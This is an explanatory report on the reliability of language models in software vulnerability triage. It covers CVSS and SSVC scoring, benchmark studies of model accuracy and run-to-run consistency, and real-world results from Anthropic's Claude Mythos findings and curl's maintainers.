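# Reliability of language models in vulnerability triage: consistency between runs and the role of human review

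## What does vulnerability triage decide, and where do language models enter it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as hand over private files or run the outsider's own code. Vulnerability triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and how soon to act on it. Software makers do this for reports about their own products. Hospitals, banks and power companies do it for the products they run, and public agencies do part of it for everyone by keeping databases of known flaws. None of them can fix everything at once, so they have to decide what to handle first.

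Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. They read a report and return a verdict, a score or a place in the queue. Like a human analyst, a model can get a case wrong. The same model may also rate the same report "urgent" on one run and "routine" on the next, even with the same settings. A team that uses a model for triage needs to know how often its answers are wrong and how often they change between runs, and to have some idea of whether a person reviewing the output would notice either problem.

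Research on the subject is recent and uneven. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 studies, all from 2024 to 2026, and excludes work that only detects flaws. Nine of the studies dealt with assessment, meaning how severe a known flaw is. Seven dealt with prioritisation, although it determines which flaws get fixed first.

### One finding, from report to repair

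Suppose a researcher reports that a company's document server will send any file on its disk to anyone who requests a specially written web address. Security staff call such a report a finding, whether or not anyone has confirmed it, and whether it came from a person, a scanner or a model.

Triage has to establish whether the reported flaw exists. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical report as containing a description, steps to reproduce the problem or a working demonstration, and the researcher's statement of the impact. An analyst follows the steps on a test server and checks whether they produce the reported result. A model used at this stage may only have to output "valid", "invalid" or "needs more information", with a reason. A model with the right tools can also run the demonstration, which gives much better evidence than judging from the text.

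The next step is to check for duplicates, since several people often report the same flaw. The model outputs the number of the matching report, or "new". A new flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, the MITRE corporation maintains the CVE list, and it and other authorised organisations assign the identifiers. Each record describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. A CVE does not prove that a flaw is real, because the vendor may still contest it, and the record is then tagged "disputed". The record also does not show whether a particular organisation runs the affected software.

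The next decision is severity, which analysts usually rate with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the industry body FIRST. In version 3, an analyst rates eight properties of the flaw. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. Together the ratings form the vector, which a fixed formula turns into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and higher scores as Critical.

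The document server's vector in CVSS 3.1 is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. In words: an attack over the network, of low complexity, with no privileges and no help from a user, unchanged scope, a high loss of confidentiality and no harm to integrity or availability. The standard gives each rating a numerical weight, and with unchanged scope the arithmetic is short:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × 1 × 1) = 3.595
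- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The sum is 7.482. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 7.5, which is High. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, "privileges required" changes from none to low and its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability then drops to 2.835 and the sum to 6.430, which gives a score of 6.5, or Medium. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting the Priorities* that many teams use a cut-off such as 7.0. For those teams, misreading one sentence about logging in is enough to stop the finding being treated as urgent.

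A model may be asked for the severity level, the score or the whole vector. It is better to ask for the vector, because a reviewer can check each rating against the report and ordinary software can calculate the score. Models sometimes get this calculation wrong. For a vector whose correct score is 10.0, Feng and colleagues got 9.8 from both DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, two models that are now old. Even when it is correct, the base score, which is the number databases usually publish, describes the flaw in general and does not account for current attacks or the organisation at risk. CVSS has optional metrics for both, but it does not recommend any action.

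Triage also has to establish whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or are likely to, because a severe flaw that nobody attacks can wait longer than a moderate one that criminals use every day. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model with more than 1,000 inputs, but, as Al Haddad and colleagues note, it does not account for the harm an attack would do to a given organisation. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used. It covers only exploitation that somebody has noticed and confirmed, so attackers may already be using a flaw that is not listed.

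The number of flaws counted as exploited depends heavily on the definition. Google's threat researchers counted 141 new flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools several catalogues including CISA's, shows 674 for the same number of months. It dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, so its count can include old flaws that were only recently listed.

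A model at this stage typically outputs one of three labels: no known exploitation, a public proof of concept (working attack code that anyone can download), or active exploitation. Its training data doesn't cover last week's attacks, so it needs a live data source. If KEV already lists the vulnerability, a database query is enough and no model is needed.

Public records don't show whether a flaw matters to a particular organisation. That depends on whether the organisation runs the affected version, whether strangers can reach the server from the internet, and what stops working if it fails. A model can rate the harm to the organisation as "low", "medium" or "high", but only if somebody supplies these facts. Al Haddad and colleagues built a test from CISA's annotated records, which contain no rating for harm to the mission because that rating depends on the organisation. They therefore wrote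 three invented settings into the prompts: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre.

The last step is to choose an action and a date. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree from CISA and Carnegie Mellon University for this step. Its four decision points are the state of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, the technical impact, and the harm to the organisation's mission and to human wellbeing. The tree leads to one of four actions. Track means monitor and defer, Track\* means monitor more closely, Attend means take some action such as a temporary protection, and Act means fix the vulnerability immediately.

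Suppose the document server is in a power plant, where the harm to the mission is high. Attackers are exploiting the flaw and can automate the attack, and the technical impact is total because every file is exposed. CISA's published tree gives Act. If only the state of exploitation changes, from active to a public proof of concept, the action becomes Attend. The action is also Attend if exploitation is still active but the server is in the leisure centre, where the harm to the mission is low. But if only the technical impact at the power plant drops from total to partial, the action is still Act. A model's answer on a decision point can therefore flip between runs without changing the action, so a study that counts flips in decision points will report more instability than one that counts flips in actions.

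SSVC does not set calendar dates or rank flaws assigned the same action. It also takes labour, because somebody has to make the four judgements for every flaw. Developers hope to save that labour with a language model, which can either output the four judgements for software to apply the decision tree, or name the action directly.

### What a wrong decision costs

The worst error is to under-rate a flaw that attackers are already using. A finding that should be rated Act but is rated Track may not be reviewed again for weeks, leaving attackers free to keep exploiting it. Such delays have become more dangerous. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute the 2026 rise in exploitation to fast, targeted attacks on high-risk flaws, and that they think attackers may be using AI to study new patches and identify the flaws they fix.

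Over-rating a vulnerability also does harm, and in some places the effects are physical. An emergency patch at a power plant can mean stopping equipment that was running safely. In a hospital, it can take a system offline while clinicians depend on it, and if staff rush the patch past testing, it may break the system. Elsewhere, over-rating mostly wastes time, because each false alarm occupies people who could have been working on a real one. Many triage errors do little harm, such as fixing a moderate flaw in an office program a week late. The harm from an error depends much more on whether attackers are active and on what the machine does than on the error's size in CVSS points.

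### The volume of flaws in 2026

Vulnerabilities are being published faster than people can analyse them. In April, NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Later counts from private trackers are higher still. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*, and the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts exceeded FIRST's forecasts for all of 2026, which were 59,427 in February and about 66,000 by June, as Salivio (2026) reported in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*.

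A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the current flow of new vulnerabilities to people searching for flaws with AI, some of whom also send maintainers large numbers of AI-written reports. Zero Day Clock notes that part of the growth since 2021 came from the CVE Program allowing more organisations to issue identifiers.

For two decades many teams avoided rating flaws themselves because NIST did it for them. Staff at its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) "enrich" a CVE by looking up public references, classifying the type of weakness, assigning CVSS ratings and listing the affected products. An experienced colleague checks the result before publication. NIST aimed to do this for every CVE. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000, 45% more than in any earlier year, but it still fell behind.

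On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped aiming for full coverage. It now schedules enrichment for three groups of flaws: those in the KEV catalogue, which it aims to handle within one business day, those in software used by the federal government, and those in software defined as critical by a 2021 presidential order. Other CVEs are still listed in the database with the status "Not Scheduled", and NIST gave the same status to its backlog of records from before March 2026. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had supplied one. NIST's announcement does not give the share of new records that will still get full analysis. As a rough guide, NIST's record output in 2025 would cover about two in five of the CVEs that VulnCheck had counted by mid-November.

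So each organisation now does more of the rating itself, which accounts for much of the interest in language models. NIST is interested too, and announced in *Shaping the NVD for the Future* that it is building a tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment. TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reports that NIST has also asked the public which parts of vulnerability management AI can automate and which should stay under human review.

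### Being right and being consistent

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a misleading measure for triage because dangerous flaws are so rare. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's figure that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, or 14 in every 1,000. A model that labelled all 1,000 as unexploited would be 98.6% accurate but would miss all 14 exploited flaws.

| | Under attack | Not under attack | Total |
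|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Model does not flag it | 4 | 976 | 980 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 986 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 98.6%. A program that never flags anything would have the same accuracy. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 10 of 14, or 0.71. The program that never flags anything has a recall of zero. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.59 here, and it is low whenever either one is low.

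Cohen's kappa also addresses the same problem, by discounting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With these totals, chance alone would produce agreement on 96.7% of the flaws, so the model's 98.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

None of these figures measures consistency between runs. If the imaginary model ran again on the same 1,000 flaws, and again caught ten of the 14 under attack and raised ten false alarms, its precision, recall, F1 and kappa would not change. But it could miss four different flaws the second time, so that its answers changed for eight of the 14. Al Haddad and colleagues ran each prompt three times and averaged the three F1 scores. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but the average doesn't show how many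 individual answers changed.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it always misreads the document server's report and believes the attacker needs an account, it will return 6.5 on every run. Repeating the run will never expose that error; only comparing the score with a reference label can. Human scorers provide the label, and they do not always agree with one another. Researchers use kappa both to compare a model with a label and to compare one run with another, so a kappa of 0.58 can describe either a model's accuracy or its run-to-run consistency.

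## How accurately do language models rate severity and urgency?

Accuracy depends mostly on what the model reads. Good models get each CVSS rating right about four times in five when they read the short, tidy description in a CVE record, and about nine times in ten if the prompt also includes similar flaws that people have already scored. They get the severity level right about half the time when they read the long report that a researcher sends in. Models seem to rate urgency even less accurately. In the main test of SSVC actions, their agreement with the reference was barely above chance. Wrong answers are more often too high than too low.

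Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, so the percentages below are not estimates of their accuracy. Several causes of the errors are likely to persist, because they lie in the vulnerability reports rather than in the models.

### Severity from a CVE description

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight ratings in the CVSS vector. The prompt contained two worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79% across the eight ratings. Always choosing the most common value for each rating would have averaged 57%.

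| Property | GPT-5 correct | Always the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges required | 72% | 50% |
| User interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

The models' 85% accuracy on attack complexity is barely better than answering "low" every time. Their 72% accuracy on privileges required is clearly better than guessing, but more than a quarter of those ratings were still wrong. The models tended to confuse "none" with "low", and that mistake alone reduced the document server's score from 7.5 to 6.5.

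An average of 79% per rating sounds better than it is, because a vector has eight ratings and one error spoils it. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all eight right would be the product of the eight accuracies:

0.85 × 0.88 × 0.72 × 0.89 × 0.77 × 0.76 × 0.78 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15

So about one vector in seven would be fully correct. The true share is probably higher, because a vague description causes several wrong ratings in the same vector, which concentrates the errors in fewer vectors. It cannot be higher than 68%, the accuracy on availability alone.

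A wrong vector does not always change the severity rating. For example, a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network, with high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, scores 9.8. If a model rates the damage to availability as low, the score falls to 9.4, which is still Critical.

A second model is a limited safeguard because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In a study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, all six models got availability wrong on the same 28.7% of CVEs and attack complexity wrong on the same 17.9%. Training a classifier to combine the models' answers raised average accuracy from 78.6% to 79.5%. The researchers attribute the shared errors to descriptions that leave out facts such as the privileges an attacker needs. Longer descriptions were no easier to score, so the missing facts seem to matter more than length.

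Examples help much more than extra models. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a fifth of about 27,000 CVEs that NVD analysts had scored. Without examples, the better set-ups got 75% to 85% of ratings right. Software then added to each prompt the 24 most similar CVEs from the other four-fifths, with their ratings. With the same basic prompt, these examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, from 76% to 91.5%. Its scores were then off by 0.6 points on average. By the same arithmetic as before, 91.5% accuracy per rating would make about half of all vectors fully correct.

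Two far smaller language models that the team trained only on this task did slightly better, at about 93% per rating. A security team with thousands of scored flaws may not need a large model for CVSS.

The retrieved examples probably help by showing the model how NVD analysts apply the standard, including habits that the standard does not state. That would explain why one general example is so little help. In the study of full bug reports described below, adding a single scored report to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points.

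The advantage disappears when nobody has scored similar flaws yet. Sanvito and colleagues also tested models on CVSS 4.0, the newest version of the standard, using the only 38 official examples they had. OpenAI's o3-mini got the most individual ratings right, 78%, but its scores were off by 2.1 points on average. A version of DeepSeek-R1 got 74% of ratings right, and its scores were off by only 1.2 points. Always choosing the most severe value got 56% right with an average error of 2.3 points, so o3-mini's scores were hardly better than this baseline. A sample of 38 is weak evidence about CVSS 4.0, but the result is a good reason to ask for the error in the score as well as the accuracy of individual ratings.

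Calculating the score with ordinary software ensures that it matches the model's vector, but the result can be less accurate than the score the model wrote. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), small models without fine-tuning wrote a score that matched their own vector in only 3.4% of cases. On a sample of 2,000 CVEs, taking the severity level from the vector instead of the level the model had written raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error in the score also rose, from 1.58 points to 2.08. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on severity levels to 69.6%, about four points above the 65.3% reached by a much older technique based on counting words.

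All of these tests used text that somebody had already cleaned up. Public discussions of possible flaws are messier and often mix the evidence with ordinary debugging. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model trained on NVD descriptions. Its average error was 0.89 points on such descriptions and 1.31 points, or 47% larger, on early public reports.

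Ma and colleagues then built a system for the messy reports. It first removes sentences unrelated to security. A large language model then rates the four properties describing how hard the attack is, and a small trained classifier rates the scope and the damage. On 851 reports, the average error fell to 0.72 points, with scores available an average of 38 days before the official ones. The comparison favors the new system, because it was designed for early reports and the older model had not been trained on any. Even so, the result suggests that teams can fix much of the difficulty with raw text if they have raw text to train on.

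### Severity from a full report

Triage is also harder because the people who report flaws want them to look serious. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and usually pay more for severe ones. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a vector for each one. The team varied whether the prompt included a worked example and whether it told the model to reason step by step, which made 30 combinations in all.

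The best combinations gave the right severity level for 49.58% of reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.17%, and a word-counting program was right for 42.92%. With only 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six points either way, so the lead over word counting may be small or nil. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%. This figure is optimistic because the team chose the training settings using results on the same 240 reports.

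Many of the errors were large. Even the best combination was off by 1.58 points on average, and in every combination at least one prediction in seven was off by more than three points. Depending on the combination, between 5% and 42% of predictions were wrong by at least two levels, such as Low instead of High or Medium instead of Critical.

The models over-rated between 45% and 91% of the reports, depending on the combination. The 45% figure is weak evidence of bias, because any score above the reference counts as over-rated, even by a tenth of a point, and an unbiased rater would score too high about half the time. One combination under-rated 47.9% of reports, so it cannot have had a strong upward bias. The severity levels are better evidence, because the benchmark contained 25 Low reports and, with a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of them. Seven of the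 eight models also put too many reports in the High class. Two versions of the word-counting program instead overused Medium, assigning it to between 151 and 183 of the 240 reports when only 94 belonged there.

### Why the errors lean upwards

Feng and colleagues compared the models' stated reasons with the agreed vectors for four reports. They found three distinctions that CVSS makes but the reports leave unclear.

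The first line separates what an attack has been shown to do from what it might lead to. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and, for instance, plant login keys. The agreed vector gives no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself discloses nothing, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. The same kind of assumption would raise the document server's score from 7.5 to 9.8. Its flaw only lets strangers read files, but a model will rate all three kinds of damage as high if it assumes that one of those files holds a password that opens the whole machine.

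The second line concerns scope, which depends on whose security authority the attack reaches, not on how bad the damage is. In an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise every system file on the computer. Scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered "changed". On the document server, that mistake alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

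The third distinction is between not knowing something and assuming the worst. Another report described a code-injection flaw in a software library, which other programs call. Whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network depends on which program calls the library, and the report did not make this clear. One model rated the flaw 9.8 after reading the original report and 7.8 after reading a restructured version that described the caller as local. The older models often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave the higher rating anyway.

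Assuming the worst case when information is missing or unclear is easier to defend than the other two habits. Sanvito and colleagues point out that the NVD itself recommends it. But this policy conflicts with another reasonable one, so a team has to tell the model which to follow. Allowing the answer "don't know" may not be enough. When Sanvito and colleagues allowed it, GPT-4o with retrieved examples used it for about 1% of ratings, and LLaMA 3 never used it.

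A high severity score is easier to justify than a low one. One believable route to serious damage is enough to support a high score, but a low score requires evidence that no such route exists, which a report rarely provides. To rate the document server's flaw as Low, an analyst would have to know that none of the exposed files contains anything sensitive. The person reporting the flaw has no reason to check this and would lose money by proving it. A model that has only the report can't justify the Low rating, even when it is correct.

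The studies of short descriptions suggest another cause. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models fall back on the most common values, such as "network" for the attack vector when an attack needs local access, or "none" for user interaction when a user has to do something. For those two properties the common value is also the severe one, so this pushes the score up. For scope, however, most models favoured the milder value, "unchanged", on short descriptions. Models in the bug-report study erred towards "changed", seemingly because dramatic writing can reverse the default.

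### Would newer models do better?

Most of the models in the bug-report study are old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1 and several small ones. The studies of CVE descriptions suggest that this matters. In those studies, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by six points per rating, and o3-mini beat it by nine when both had to produce the whole vector without examples. Feng and colleagues argue that model age matters little because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored no better than GPT-4o, but that result is weak evidence about models two years newer.

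Feng and colleagues also tested two models from 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but on only four reports. With a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, Opus calculated every score correctly, which the older models had not done. A current frontier model also answered the Microsoft Word question correctly, although it may have reproduced the answer from its training data, since the example is in the specification. Haiku and Opus both marked the attack vector and the privileges as undetermined on all three library reports once the prompt allowed it.

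Opus still built chains of consequences. One report showed that a user could change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the vulnerability 6.1. That is too high if the NVD's score of 3.5 is used as the label, and too low if Huntr's 8.1 is used. The people who agreed Huntr's score had also counted the takeover.

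Feng and colleagues then had a model rewrite the report as a form, with separate fields for what the demonstration showed, what the reporter claimed and what nobody had established. Opus gave a score of 4.2 based on the form. An earlier version, which explicitly stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, produced a score of 2.4. The wording of a form can therefore change the score almost as much as using a form does. Newer models will probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes and apply written rules better, but they cannot supply a fact missing from the report, and a more capable model may be better at imagining what an attacker could do next.

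### Urgency

Severity is only part of what triage has to settle. Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether models could make the four judgements behind an SSVC action. They drew 384 CVEs from CISA's annotated records and used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek-R1. These were cheap models of 2024 and early 2025, chosen partly because the premium ones cost too much, so the study is a starting point and not a measure of what models can do now. The team tried twelve prompting methods and three invented organisations, and ran everything three times:

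384 CVEs × 4 models × 12 methods × 3 organisations × 3 trials = 165,888 queries

The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0.7, so answers could vary between trials. The averaged scores don't show this variation. The models returned the four judgements, and ordinary software applied the decision tree.

Gemini had the highest F1 scores for the state of exploitation (0.79), whether attackers can automate the attack (0.66) and technical impact (0.65). The four prompting methods that included worked examples did best, while self-consistency, which has no examples, peaked at 0.64. No model scored above 0.43 on harm to the mission and to wellbeing, partly because the reference label for the power company was "high" for every flaw. A model that rated a trivial flaw there as harmless was therefore marked wrong.

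These scores are reasonable, apart from the last, but the resulting actions agreed poorly with the reference. For the power company, Cohen's kappa between the models' actions and the reference ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, hardly better than chance. On a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses such as Attend instead of Act, only DeepSeek reached the range that researchers usually call fair.

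Errors in separate judgements compound. F1 is not a probability, but as a rough guide, a model with a 0.79, 0.66 and 0.65 chance of getting the first three judgements right would get all three right only about a third of the time. The effect of an error on the recommended action depends on the structure of the decision tree. For a flaw that has no known exploitation, cannot be automated by attackers and has partial technical impact, the correct action is Track for every organisation. The table uses CISA's tree to show which actions result when a model misjudges this flaw.

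| What the model gets wrong | Power company | Leisure centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Track | Track |
| Reports a public proof of concept | Track\* | Track |
| Says attackers can automate it | Attend | Track |
| Calls the technical impact total | Track\* | Track |
| All three | Attend | Track |

At the power company, each of these mistakes raises the action, and none can lower it, because Track is the lowest action. Most of the reference actions there were Track, so even random errors would produce over-rating. At the leisure centre, the same mistakes don't change the action, provided the model rates the harm as low, because only active exploitation can raise a flaw above Track there. A kappa measured at a power company therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other organisations.

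All four models over-rated more often than they under-rated, and all but Gemini produced more over-rated actions than correct ones. Gemini produced about 22,200 correct actions and 11,900 over-rated ones. It was the most accurate model, but it also under-rated more often than any other. Under-rating is the dangerous kind of error, and a team that chose Gemini on accuracy alone would not have noticed the problem.

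*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better on flaws newer than their training data than on older ones, which they may have read about in training. It used the same 384 CVEs, half older and half newer, and three of the same models, leaving out DeepSeek. The average F1 was 0.39 on the older flaws and 0.44 on the newer ones. Gemini's best score for exploitation also rose, from 0.77 to 0.82.

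The team suggests that the training data contained outdated and conflicting accounts of the older flaws, such as early reports from before anyone had published an attack. This is plausible but untested, and the newer flaws may instead have been easier to rate or had clearer records. The difference is also statistically weak (p = 0.075), since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 13. The test treats the 144 scores on each side as independent, although they come from the same few models rating the same flaws, so even this p-value overstates the precision. The safest reading is that seeing a flaw in training gave these models no visible advantage.

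Researchers can also test urgency ratings by having a model rank flaws and counting how many exploited ones land near the top. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* assumes that an organisation can fix only 10% of all CVEs. Choosing at random would cover 10% of the exploited flaws. Rankings by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 covered about 20%, and Gemini 2.5 about 35%. EPSS, which is free, covered 80%. Empirical Security sells a competing model, for which it reports 95%, and it tested language models that are now old, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The gap between 35% and 80% is large enough that the basic result is probably right. EPSS draws on fresh data about attacks, which a language model working from a description lacks. The language models also used only a few distinct scores, which left many flaws tied.

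### What the studies have not measured

All of these tests measure accuracy as agreement with a published label. Ullah and colleagues note that a high score mainly shows that a model can learn the pattern of published ratings, and does not show that it judges severity better than an analyst. None of the 23 studies in their review runs a controlled comparison with analysts. Twelve offer some kind of explanation, but none tests whether a model's explanation changes an analyst's decision.

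Few of the studies train on earlier flaws and test on later ones, even though triage teams always have to rate new flaws. Only seven made code, data or prompts public, so outsiders can't repeat most of the work on newer models. Severity studies report accuracy per rating or average error in points, while ranking studies report how many exploited flaws came near the top. An accuracy of 79% per rating therefore doesn't show whether a model would put the right ten flaws at the top of a team's queue.

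## What happened when organisations used models to triage real findings?

Every flaw in a benchmark has an agreed label, but a working security team learns whether a model was right only when somebody reproduces the finding or when the software's maintainers, who look after its code, accept or refuse it. Three organisations have published enough detail to show this process. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find and rate flaws in open-source software. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, uses Claude to sort the reports that outsiders send in. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, receive reports of flaws in their code.

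The models were much better at spotting real defects than at judging how much they mattered. Reviewers confirmed more than nine in ten of the Anthropic findings they checked but lowered many of the severity ratings. In one batch of 45 reports, curl's maintainers agreed that 41 described a real problem but accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

### Whether Anthropic's findings were real

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers, because of its skill at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to search for flaws. Each copy of the model received a program's source code, one file to concentrate on and a request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote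 a report with a proof of concept. Another copy then triaged the report by checking whether the flaw was "real and interesting", in order to discard flaws that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.

Anthropic then hired human reviewers from outside security firms, six firms by May, to reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write to the maintainers. Many of the early findings were errors in how programs handle memory, which are unusually easy to check. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory it should not, so a report that triggers the tool is very hard to fake. Firefox's developers had earlier received reports of 112 such bugs from an older Claude model, and all 112 were real.

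By 22 May, the search had covered more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for the programme.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
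|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Both confirmation rates are high, but they cover only the reviewed findings, which in November were 17% of the total. Echo, the software security company that compiled the May figures for Help Net Security, warned that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's numbers support the warning. Claude had rated only 27% of all candidates High or Critical, but about 1,750 of the 1,900 reviewed findings had one of those ratings. By subtraction, reviewers also confirmed around 140 of the 150 or so lower-rated findings, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

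The rates also depend on what Anthropic counts as real. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings in the true positive rate. A firm can therefore confirm a bug that somebody has already reported, or one that the maintainer later dismisses because the project never claimed to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can also be mistaken, and suggests the number of patches as a more reliable measure of the programme's effect. The 94.2% rate is good evidence that the code usually misbehaves in the way Claude describes, but much weaker evidence that maintainers would call the result a vulnerability.

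### How severe they were

By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues reported that the contractors' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "High" would be within one level of every rating except "Low".

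The ratings did worse on a larger sample. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated High or Critical, with these results in Anthropic's update:

- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and still High or Critical.
- 493 (28.1%) were real but less severe.
- 165 (9.4%) were not real.

Even among the real findings, only 69% kept a High or Critical rating. Exact agreement was lower if any of these moved from Critical to High. The earlier 89% agreement therefore did not hold, even though Anthropic again paid most of the reviewers.

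Echo then compared Claude's ratings for 27 published CVEs with those from independent CVSS scoring and the maintainers.

| Severity | Claude | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 27 ratings differed. Claude's rating was too high in 13 of those cases and too low in one, which involved a flaw in the command-line tool jq. Only one of its eight Critical ratings remained Critical.

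Two of the downgrades show what a model can miss when it works from source code. Temporal Server runs long jobs for several teams or customers on shared machines and keeps them apart in "namespaces". Claude found that an attacker in one namespace could control jobs in another and rated the flaw Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low. To exploit it, an attacker must already control a namespace that holds a privileged internal credential, and even then can reach only jobs they already know about. The other flaw was in MinIO, a file-storage server. Claude rated it Critical, an outside firm rated it High, and the maintainers settled on Medium because the attack needs the administrator's own access token and only lets the attacker read data.

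In both cases the code did lack a check, but it did not show who normally holds the credential or what that person can already do. This kind of fact greatly affects scores. If only an administrator could reach the flaw in the document server from the earlier example, "privileges required" would change from none to high, and the score would fall from 7.5 to 4.9. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, had noticed the same weakness when it tried Mythos Preview in May. It found that the model was extremely powerful for auditing source code but tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

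The 89% from April and the 48% exact agreement in Echo's comparison can both be correct. Anthropic's contractors judged the April reports, while maintainers, who know how people deploy their software, influenced many of the later ratings. In the MinIO case, the contractor's rating fell between Claude's and the maintainers'. Maintainers are not neutral either, because a low score makes their product look better.

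The types of fault also differed. The April findings were mainly memory errors, whose damage follows fairly directly from the code, while Temporal and MinIO had access control faults. The sample of 27 is also small, so the 48% is uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way.

Echo's sample also exaggerates how one-sided the errors are. Claude had rated 23 of the 27 flaws High or Critical, and a wrong Critical rating can only be too high. Even an unbiased model's ratings would look inflated in a sample like this. The inflation still matters to security teams that work from the top of a sorted list, because they will see these cases first.

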